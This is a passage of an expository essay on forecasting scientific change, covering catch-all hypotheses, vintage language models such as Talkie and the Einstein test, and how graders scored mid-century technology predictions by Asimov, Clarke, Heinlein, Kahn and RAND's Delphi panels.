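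Neither side has counted how many alternatives scientists miss today, but a simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose each scientist has a 1% chance of thinking of a missing alternative. If 1,000 scientists search independently, the chance that they all miss it is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If they share so many assumptions that they are equivalent to only 20 independent searchers, the chance is 82% (0.99²⁰). Devitt's reply works only if the first figure is closer to the truth, while Stanford's complaint about grants gives reason to fear that the second is. A thousand copies of one AI model would have much the same weakness, because they would also share assumptions.

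Some ideas are out of everyone's reach for a time. General relativity uses the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann set out in 1854, so having more physicists in 1750 would hardly have helped anyone find it. The reply to Stanford is therefore fairly good when the missing theory can be built from known concepts, but poor when it needs a concept that nobody has. Most rival plans for spending the foundation's $50 million on pandemics can probably be built from known concepts, so the reply is fairly good there.

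### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of probability call the option "none of the above" a catch-all hypothesis. In the foundation's case, the catch-all gets the 15%, while clean air gets 60% and vaccines get 25%. Because probabilities have to add up to 1, a reasoner that leaves out the catch-all is claiming that its list covers every possibility.

The difficulty begins when evidence comes in. To update on a piece of evidence, Bayes' theorem needs the probability of that evidence under each hypothesis. Suppose a large new trial finds that filters made no difference to infections. The model might put the chance of this result at 10% if the clean-air plan is best and at 40% if the vaccine plan is best. But what is the chance if the best plan is one that nobody has thought of? The catch-all lumps together every unknown plan, and these would fit the trial to very different degrees. The answer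 matters a great deal:

| Assumed chance of the trial result under the catch-all | Clean air afterwards | Vaccines afterwards | Catch-all afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The same trial could make unknown plans either less likely or three times as likely. But in every row, vaccines end up ahead of clean air by five to three, because the catch-all cancels out when we compare two known plans. For this reason, the philosopher Wesley Salmon recommended that scientists compare the theories they have and leave the catch-all out. That is good advice for choosing between theories, but it doesn't help with a whether-forecast, which depends on the probability that all the known options are wrong.

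A catch-all predicts almost nothing for the same reason. Before the trial, the model's probability for the result is (0.6 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.4) + 0.15*x*, where *x* is the unknown chance of the result under the catch-all. Since *x* could be anything from 0 to 1, the total could be anything from 0.16 to 0.31. For any event, the width of this range equals the probability of the catch-all, which is 0.15 here. A model that gives the catch-all 90% therefore predicts hardly anything, even if 90% is a sensible figure.

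Unknown theories still face some constraints. Any serious replacement for Newton's theory of gravity had to imply that the planets would keep moving roughly as they always had. If a plan the foundation hasn't listed turns out to be better, it will still have to work on real viruses and cost no more than $50 million. But these constraints are mostly things everybody already believed, so the foundation doesn't need a self-forecast to learn them.

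The probability given to the catch-all does limit other forecasts. Suppose the model fully trusts the evaluator and gives the catch-all 15%. By the limit on reversals, the chance that the evaluator's credence in "none of the plans listed in 2026" reaches 0.5 is at most 30%. If the model puts that chance at 50%, either the 15% is too low or the model doesn't fully trust the evaluator.

### Where the number could come from

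During and after the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 12 species appear only once among them, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 12%.

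The foundation could do this with reasons for rejection. Suppose reviewers rejected 40 of 100 earlier recommendations, gave one main reason each time, and cited ten of those reasons only once. The chance that the next rejection will have a new reason is then about 10/40, or 25%. If the chance of rejection is 40%, reviewers have about a 10% chance of rejecting the next recommendation for a new reason. This estimate assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. It also covers only reasons that are new to the list but use concepts reviewers already had, so it may badly underestimate how often a later evaluator will use a concept that nobody has today.

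*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) applies a related method to language models. It builds on work by Kalai and Vempala, who used "missing mass", the total probability of everything absent from a sample, to explain why models make things up. The experiments varied the share of facts that appeared exactly once in a model's training data, then tested the model on questions with exact answers from after that data ends. In two families of models, a larger share of once-only facts led to more correct new answers. This suggests that the pattern of known facts contains some information about how much is left to find. But the theory grew out of work on made-up facts, so a model's readiness to produce new statements is not by itself a reason to trust them more.

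When a person considers a possibility for the first time, philosophers and economists call it awareness growth. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, a rule for how the person's probabilities should change. Some probability moves from the old possibilities to the new one, but the odds between the old ones stay the same. If someone thought clean air was 2.4 times as likely as vaccines to be the better plan before a third plan came up, they should still think so afterwards.

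The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, who have written the fullest recent treatment of awareness growth, reject this as a general rule. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who said she would be working late, go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. This should change the odds between the two explanations you already had, because an innocent friendship now fits the evidence much better.

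They are right, and the same could easily happen to the foundation. Suppose someone points out that technicians visited the schools with filters every month and told teachers to open the windows. The staff had never considered this. The trials now support filters less strongly, while the case for vaccines is unaffected, so the odds between the two plans change. The foundation couldn't have calculated this change beforehand, because the calculation requires the idea about the windows.

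In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson point out that people can nevertheless learn to recognise when their awareness is likely to grow. It is likely to grow, for example, in a three-year-old field that has produced five new explanations since January. People in such a field may be able to predict how often new ideas will appear without knowing what they will be, much as a patent office can forecast the number of applications without knowing the inventions.

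### Language models that stop in the past

A researcher could test a forecaster on the many ideas in history that were new at the time, but people and models today have already heard of them. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't solve this. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions don't reliably remove what the model learned about later events.

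This knowledge is easy to mistake for insight. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. One pair was Einstein's account of moving bodies and Lorentz's, and another was dark energy and the theory that grey dust makes distant supernovae look dim. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when it saw the real names, but in only 48%, no better than guessing, when every name was replaced. It still got relativity right every time, because the formula is recognisable even with its symbols renamed.

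Researchers have therefore begun to build vintage language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. One of these, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from English books, newspapers, patents and court cases published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe it in *Introducing talkie* as the largest vintage model they know of.

Levine and colleagues collected nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature, covering the 1840s to the 2000s, and used Talkie to measure how surprising each one was. A language model gives every piece of text a probability, and the less probable the text, the more bits a computer would need to encode it with the model's help. Surprise is this number of bits divided by the text's length in bytes, where a byte is about one letter. For a 100-letter description, a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per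 byte means that the model gives it a probability about a million times lower.

Surprise rose for events after the 1930 cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *A Language Model from 1913*, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Their model, TypewriterLM, has a 1913 cutoff and about seven billion parameters. Surprise began to rise around each vintage model's cutoff but stayed flat for the modern Llama-3.1-8B, so the rise does not come only from later descriptions being harder for any model to predict.

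This is good evidence that the cutoffs work but poor evidence about forecasting. The score measures how improbable the words are, so unfamiliar names and inventions raise it. A model might assign a high probability to a military coup somewhere and still assign a very low one to the sentence reporting it, because the name of the officer who led it wasn't in the training data.

Surprise also doesn't measure how much people would have to revise their beliefs. The result of the 1952 US presidential election contradicts nothing that people believed in 1930. "The continents move" uses only words that a reader in 1930 knew, and the idea was already in print, but accepting it meant giving up a basic belief for most geologists. A model could still find the election report much more surprising than the sentence about continents. In both tests, the model also reacts to a description that somebody else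 supplies. A self-forecaster has to give its probability before the new idea arrives, and neither test had a model predict which of its beliefs would fail.

The plateau is particularly hard to interpret. The 1990s might have seemed no more strange than the 1960s to a mind from 1930, or further strangeness might hardly affect the score once most of a description refers to unknown things.

Giving a model the word for a new idea doesn't give it the idea either. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a classical Chinese language model that, when asked about the internet, explained it in the language of Qing dynasty officials as something to do with manufacturing quotas. Asked whether a cat could be emperor, it said yes and then discussed filial piety. The foundation's model might explain a concept from 2036 just as wrongly, and nobody in 2026 would be able to tell.

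### How later facts get in

A vintage model is useful only if its training data contains nothing from after the cutoff, and later facts are hard to keep out. Talkie's answers named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his main laws. They also included some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This leakage may have distorted the chart of surprise. If the training data included text about the 1940s, the events of that decade would look less surprising than they should, and the chart would show the rise in surprise too late.

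Modern text gets into collections of old books in several ways. A modern editor adds an introduction or a footnote, or a library records the wrong date. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a journal. The library catalogue dated it by the year the series began, so volumes from decades after 1913 passed the filter. Newer software for reading scanned pages is more accurate than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts. The older software makes so many mistakes that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from its output as from a human transcription. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%.

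Leaks can also enter after the main training, when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude models at this stage to judge Talkie's answers and to chat with it for practice. After this training, an earlier version of Talkie answered in listicles, a style that was uncommon in 1930.

Luo and colleagues tried to measure how much knowledge of later events gets through to vintage models. They asked several of these models about 1,744 events and had a modern model check the answers. The conversational version of Talkie showed some real knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, or about nine out of 1,025. When the right year was also required, the rate was 0.0%.

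These rates are reassuringly low, but the test can't detect a leaked fact that the model didn't retain. By the looser standard, it detected only 53% of the pre-cutoff events that were supposed to be in Talkie's training data, and only 13.5% for GPT-1900, a smaller pre-1900 model. A test that misses so many of these events will also miss many leaks. A few leaks hardly matter in a study of average surprise, but a single footnote about Einstein could invalidate a test of whether a model can come up with relativity on its own.

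### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar proposal, in which a system would be given only the knowledge that came before some great breakthrough and have to rediscover that breakthrough.

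A model that described relativity from the evidence of 1911 would be making a perfect what-forecast. This is consistent with MacIntyre's argument, because the model would have invented relativity as well as predicted it. Success would still be important for self-forecasts, because a system that can find the replacement for its own idea doesn't need to predict that somebody else will.

So far nobody has come close. Philip Ball described the attempts in *Nature* in 2026, and *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) covered them in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then told it about observations that physicists later explained with new theories, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about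 a person in an elevator. The model occasionally produced something interesting, and once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is not far from the idea of light quanta. But it didn't develop the idea, and it usually failed, imitating the phrases of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

Even a success would have been hard to interpret, because Hla chose the clues with hindsight. A physicist in 1900 had a long list of unexplained results and didn't know that the photoelectric effect was one of the few that would lead to new physics. The elevator is an even bigger hint, because it supplies much of Einstein's insight, which was largely that a person falling freely feels no weight.

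The repeated failures fit an argument by Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *LLMs can’t jump*. He distinguishes deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, from induction, which generalises from many observations. He argues that Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by induction, and that nobody can deduce a theory's basic premises, because deduction starts from them. Einstein therefore needed abduction, the invention of a new explanation. Zahavy thinks language models are structurally incapable of abduction. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) gives the similar example of Max Planck, who assumed that energy comes in fixed amounts, although this did not fit classical mechanics.

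Zahavy makes a good case that deduction and induction weren't enough for Einstein. The claim that language models can do nothing else is much weaker, though some evidence supports it. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from them, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, and every one was wrong. But in May 2026 an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Mullainathan calls this real conceptual progress because the system introduced some small new abstractions, though it also relied on ideas already in the mathematical literature. That result is hard to reconcile with a structural barrier to inventing concepts, although a system that can invent small concepts may not be able to invent large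 ones.

The vintage models are also very weak by present standards, so their failures prove little. On a test of everyday common sense, Talkie scored about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. None of the models in Talkie's family could have read about computer programs. Levine and colleagues showed them example programs and asked for new ones. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, a model given a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter forward wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

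The strongest modern models are far more capable. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of theoretical physics problems that physicists had solved but never published. A leading expert needs about a day for each, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. These problems require hard work with concepts physicists already have, so they aren't an Einstein test. Nobody knows what a model that capable would do with the evidence available in 1911.

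There is only so much old text to train on, so the Einstein test as Hassabis described it may always be a test of fairly weak systems, unless researchers learn to get much more out of the same text. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1931, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Luo and colleagues had 54 billion tokens for their 1913 model.

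Vintage models are also better at recognising a suitable answer than at writing one. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compiled 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Of the models they scored by the probability assigned to authentic answers from the period, Talkie came first. When models had to write the answers, vintage models did much worse than commercial ones. The Einstein test requires a model to write the answer, which is the harder task for vintage models. Choosing the most promising of several candidate theories would be easier for them, but someone would have to write the candidates, and the true theory would be among them.

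### Forecasting the next few years of science

Modern models can take a less dramatic version of the test on discoveries made after their training cutoffs. They are far more capable than Talkie, and researchers don't need to filter old text. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models this way in eight scientific fields. Extra information about earlier research improved their forecasts but left a large gap. When GPT-5.4 predicted timing, the gap due to poor forecasting was more than six times the gap due to missing knowledge. Stronger models have come out since, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. The result still suggests that knowing a field well doesn't automatically make a model good at predicting where the field will go next.

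Scientists' future questions may be easier to predict than their answers. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a system that reads only papers published before a certain date, looks for apparent conflicts between them, and proposes research questions. Its score depends on what scientists in the field worked on over the next five years. The proposed questions are close to where-forecasts, and they get around MacIntyre's argument in the same way as the boulder, by describing a gap without having to fill it.

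When people reviewed the 16 most promising conflicts the system had found, only one was a genuine contradiction. The foundation's staff should expect something similar if they ask their model to list the results that don't fit its plan. Most of the apparent conflicts may be differences in method or wording, so someone who knows the field will have to check them before anyone treats the list as a forecast of where new ideas will come from.

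## How mid-century forecasts scored

The tests of present-day models cover a few years of science at most. For longer forecasts, the best evidence comes from mid-20th-century predictions about the world in 2000 or 2014, which several groups have since graded. Nearly all of these predictions were about inventions and their consequences, not about the forecasters' own mistakes. But the graders had much the same job as the foundation's 2036 evaluator. They had to read an old statement, decide what it meant, and compare it with facts its author never saw.

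### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common objection was that people are bad at predicting the distant future. In 2022 he commissioned a small company, Arb Research, to test the objection on Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Nobody had made them famous for the accuracy of their nonfiction, so he hoped to avoid picking people who had happened to be right. (The precaution isn't perfect, since writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly may be less likely to stay famous.)

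Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how Arb scored the predictions. Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them by computer and by hand for predictions involving technology. Graders then marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also recorded whether each was about what technology could do or how it would affect the economy or culture.

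Finally, they rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that people generally knew it already, a 3 that it was speculative but followed a trend, and a 5 that there was no trend to go on. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. The job took about eight weeks, and Arb offered $5 for every cell of its spreadsheet that a reader could correct.

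These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Asimov, difficulty 4 or 5 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% |
| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Clarke, difficulty 4 or 5 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |
| Heinlein, difficulty 4 or 5 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% |

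In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke correctly predicted in 1964 that satellites would let someone do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. One of Heinlein's two predictions about the common cold was bound to be right, because he wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

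Karnofsky thinks Asimov looks impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein unserious, and he calls the overall record "fine", though he admits there is no benchmark for "fine". But the predictions were casual remarks by novelists, with little reasoning and no probabilities, and he expects people who work harder at forecasting to do at least as well. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022) gives Arb's own verdict, that the predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

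The difficulty ratings don't fully make up for the missing benchmark, as they were meant to. Asimov and Clarke both did better on their difficult predictions than on the rest, when they should have done worse. The samples are small, so this may be chance. But the graders rated difficulty in 2022, when they could find out how things had turned out, and it is easy to mistake a detailed prediction that came true for a prescient one. Karnofsky disagreed with one rating. Clarke's remark about Tahiti and Bali was in the difficult group when Karnofsky first drafted his essay, and Arb later lowered its rating to a 3.

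### What to do with the ambiguous ones

The last column of the table depends on a decision that has nothing to do with the writers. Suppose graders look at 100 old predictions and find that 40 are clearly right, 35 are clearly wrong and 25 are ambiguous. They can report any of these scores:

| Treatment of the 25 ambiguous predictions | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as wrong | 40/100 | 40% |
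| Leave them out | 40/75 | 53% |
| Count them as right | 65/100 | 65% |

The forecaster has gone from mostly wrong to mostly right because Arb's middle category was counted differently, although no judgement about any prediction has changed. Each way of counting it has some justification. A grader might count a near miss as a miss, leave out a prediction that nobody can interpret because it is no evidence either way, or give credit for coming close when the question is whether the forecaster had roughly the right picture. But the category mixes near misses with statements that nobody can interpret, and these deserve different treatment.

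Karnofsky left the whole category out. His counts make it possible to work out what the other rules would have given:

| | Ambiguous counts as wrong | Left out | Counts as right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov, all | 35% | 44% | 56% |
| Clarke, all | 40% | 47% | 54% |
| Heinlein, all | 28% | 32% | 39% |
| Asimov, technology only | 48% | 73% | 83% |

Heinlein comes last under every scoring rule, but whether Asimov or Clarke did better depends on the rule. Of the high percentages in the study, Asimov's score for predictions about technology alone is the most impressive but also the least reliable, because eight of the 23 predictions were ambiguous.

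Whether a self-forecast scores well can depend on the same choice. Suppose the 100 items are recommendations, "right" means the evaluator clearly revised them, and a model gave each a 0.65 chance of revision. Its Brier score is about 0.23 if the ambiguous verdicts count as revisions and about 0.30 if they don't. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 would score 0.25.

### Luu's objections

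The programmer Dan Luu criticized this kind of grading at length in his own study of futurists, published in September 2022. He agrees that statements nobody can interpret should be left out, but he would keep the near misses and count them as wrong. He says this lowers the three writers' scores substantially.

Luu's more serious complaint is that many of the predictions Arb marked as clearly right aren't predictions. One is that people "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster creativity, which would be true whatever happened. Another is a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. A third is that the effects of pollution will become more apparent, which only extends a trend already under way. Luu would have marked others wrong on a strict reading. He also points out that Karnofsky uses a score earned on vague statements to defend much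 more precise forecasts.

Luu is right about the vague statements. No evidence could count against "may well", so a grader who marks such a statement right inflates the score. But he did not regrade the three writers, so nobody knows how far a strict reading of every item would lower their scores. He expects their scores to stay well above those of the futurists he did grade.

He took those futurists from a list on Wikipedia, and most scored very low. He gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others, such as Alvin Toffler, were too vague to score. For contrast, he added some people he remembered as accurate. Steve Yegge, a programmer who wrote in 2004 about the next five to ten years of his own industry, got 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100% because he had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against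 people who had made rash claims.

These percentages aren't comparable with Arb's or with one another. Caplan got his perfect score by predicting that dramatic things won't happen, which is useful but wouldn't have helped anyone foresee smartphones. Luu acknowledges that choosing the good forecasters from memory could bias the comparison. He also says Yegge would score seven or eight out of nine under the lenient grading that futurists usually get, rather than the four and a half implied by his 50%. Yegge read the strict review and the discussion of it, and thought people had been too generous.

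Two graders scored Kurzweil's predictions very differently. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who co-founded a company with Kurzweil, put his accuracy at 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Luu went through the list Diamandis cited and found four correct out of the 59 he could rate.

The same ratings can give different scores depending on how they are combined. In 2020 volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). When all their ratings are pooled, 12% are "true" and 52% are "false". Luu objects to pooling because the volunteers chose which predictions to skip. He prefers to average the ratings for each prediction first. Averaging pulls results towards the middle of the scale, so both shares fall, to three of the 105 predictions (3%) for "true"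 and 32 (30%) for "false".

### A language model as the grader

Grading by hand is slow, and a later evaluator would probably be a machine. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer (2025) tried to reproduce part of Arb's work with OpenAI's models of the time. He had them extract the predictions about technology from one Asimov article in the *Toronto Star* and grade each one on Arb's scale.

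Arb's readers found 14 predictions in the article. In the run that Spicer reports, the model listed 15, and these covered ten of Arb's 14. It graded seven of those ten the same as Arb did. Two of the four it missed were about fertility, and Spicer suspects the model didn't classify them as technological. It had probably merged the other two, about a space station and a return to the Moon, with similar predictions.

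Seven out of ten is promising, but with so few cases the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's, because the model usually graded more harshly. He expects more examples would raise agreement to about 90%. The model could then reproduce most of Arb's grades at lower cost, but that agreement would not be evidence that the grades were correct. If Luu is right that Arb was too generous, the model's original, harsher grades may have been more accurate.

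Even the number of predictions each model found varied between runs. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 in the same article, although Spicer had set it to be as consistent as possible. The reasoning model o1 found between 12 and 17. Both models are now old, and stronger ones may be more consistent. But the task is part of the problem, because an essay doesn't contain a definite number of predictions.

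Human graders also have to decide how to count a sentence that contains several predictions. In a single sentence of his 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke predicted that the descendants of factory robots would take up more upscale jobs. Arb's spreadsheet splits that sentence into five predictions. It counts four as right (robots as undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters and nuclear plant inspectors) and one as wrong (robots as companions).

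### A hundred very likely innovations

*The Year 2000* (1967), by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, Kahn's think tank. It lists 100 technical innovations as "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002) scored these forecasts in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, and Muehlhauser (2016) reviews that scoring in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

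Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate each forecast independently as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were rated near the bottom.

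The averaging rule has odd effects. If seven judges give a forecast a 2 and one gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, even though seven of the eight think it came true. If four judges say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2 and it passes. Muehlhauser notes that averaging ranked categories isn't strictly proper, but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result.

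Kahn and Wiener, unlike the novelists, indicated how confident they were. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive by 2000, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive by then. If so, they were far too confident. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a hard general-knowledge question tend to be right 70% to 80% of the time.

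Another reading is that they agreed only that 90 to 95 of the innovations had a good chance. Muehlhauser rejects this because the book then lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which it calls even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one mean a probability of 83%, so anything more likely than the second list should be above that.

The Brier score shows how little depends on the interpretation:

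| Probability given to each of the 100 | Brier score if 45 come true |
| --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 |

Even if "very likely" meant only 65%, Kahn and Wiener would have scored better by giving every prediction a 50% chance. Karnofsky accepts that they were overconfident but regards that as a separate failing. In his view, a forecaster who gets 45% of interesting predictions right has told people something, whatever confidence he attached to them. That is a fair defence of the list as a source of ideas, but it doesn't apply to a self-forecast, which consists entirely of a probability.

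### The RAND survey

Gordon and Helmer, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, tried to improve long-range forecasts by combining the judgments of many experts (*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, 1964). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. This keeps a persuasive speaker or a senior colleague from swaying the group. They approached about 150 people, and 82 took part, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, covering scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons, each answered four rounds of questions.

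The panel on breakthroughs first listed 49 inventions that were needed and feasible within 50 years. For every invention, each expert then estimated the probability that it would arrive in each of a series of future periods. From these answers, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert thought the invention had an even chance of arriving. For reliable weather forecasts, half the experts put that year at 1975 or earlier, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.

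These forecasts are probabilities, so they could be scored. If the experts were well calibrated, about half the items should have arrived by their even-chance year. But someone would first have to decide when each item arrived. One item, as reworded for the third round, was the feasibility of correcting hereditary defects through molecular engineering, and its median date was 2000. A grader could say it came early, in 1990, when doctors first tried gene therapy on a child, or late, in 2023, when regulators first approved a gene-editing treatment.

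The wording also affected the forecasts. When the panel first considered drugs that control personality, the median date was 2050. In the next round, a few months later, the question was more precise and the median was 2000. Gordon and Helmer say they can't tell whether the experts had changed their minds, since the panel's membership had also changed a little.

RAND's own look back is much less systematic than Albright's. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, picks out examples and gives no overall score. The hits include artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation. The misses include control over gravity and ageing. The experts also expected the world's population to reach 8 billion in 2100, but it was already 7.8 billion when Bauman wrote. One expert predicted that people would breed intelligent apes and whales for low-grade labour, and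 Bauman responds that various militaries were already training marine mammals to find mines. The article is light-hearted, but it shows how easily a lenient grader can find something that resembles a wild prediction.

Experts who graded their own forecasts could be much harsher. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports a review of a 1969 Delphi study by its own contributors. They found their forecasts too optimistic, and many had become thoroughly disillusioned with the whole project.

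### Which predictions came true

An overall score hides large differences between fields. When Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields, about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than 50% in every other field. He attributes the difference to steady trends in the underlying technology. As computing got cheaper, more people could build things with it, which kept the trend going.

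The economist John Kay reads the same book differently. He thinks people who extended past trends from 1966 would have expected too much change in materials, transport, medicine and daily life, and too little in electronics. This is compatible with Albright's 80%, because grading by a deadline marks a forecast wrong if the change comes late but not if it comes early. A forecast that businesses will use computers everywhere by 2000 is right even if the change comes sooner and goes further than the forecaster imagined.

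The kind of claim matters as well as the field. Subtracting the predictions about technology alone from Karnofsky's totals leaves those about its effects on the economy or culture. Without the ambiguous ones, the results are:

| | Technology alone | Its effects on the economy or culture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
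| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

Each writer was better at predicting machines than at predicting what people would do with them. Together, the three were right in 51% of their predictions about machines and 35% of those about people's use of them. The gap stays above ten percentage points whether the ambiguous predictions count as right or wrong. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared a different set of predictions, all American, with what happened. It also found that those about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. This is one of the few findings here that holds across different forecasters, graders and scoring rules. It is a problem for the foundation, whose plan depends on whether schools will maintain their filters as well as on whether the filters work.

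It is less clear whether expertise helps. Luu concludes that good forecasters know their subject deeply, while bad ones apply a single big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understand. Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the subject being forecast. Luu picked his few good forecasters already knowing they had done well, so Wise's evidence is stronger, though it concerns a much earlier period.

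The length of a forecast should also affect its accuracy, but this effect is hard to separate from differences in scoring. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues found that 38% to 39% of technology forecasts succeeded when they looked up to ten years ahead, but only 14% when they looked further. Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead, and 45% of their forecasts succeeded. However, their forecasts counted as correct if the event happened in any year up to 2000. Each forecast in the 2013 study named the year of the event, so it may have had only one or two years in which to be right.

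Many of these studies find that somewhat under half of the predictions came true. It would be a mistake to apply that rate to the foundation's plan as if it were a constant. People who publish predictions avoid the obvious and the absurd, and people who grade them tend to drop the trivial ones. The remaining claims could easily have gone either way, so a score not far from half may reflect how people choose predictions more than how well they foresee the future.

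### Graders who know the answer and still disagree

These later graders all had decades of additional evidence about everything they judged, and most could look up what had happened in a few minutes. They still disagreed. For example, Albright's judges differed greatly in how many of the 100 forecasts they thought had come true.

Raters agreed most where a forecast had a plain meaning, such as direct broadcasts from satellites to homes. They agreed least on items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which could refer to almost anything. The disputes about Arb's grades are similar. Around 1950, Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic brain, would control all aircraft. Arb and one reader both knew how air traffic control works, but they disagreed about what the prediction meant. Arb marked it right, apparently because planes have autopilots. The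 reader objected that Heinlein had meant central control by computer. Arb then moved the prediction to "ambiguous", and the reader replied that it was a complete miss.

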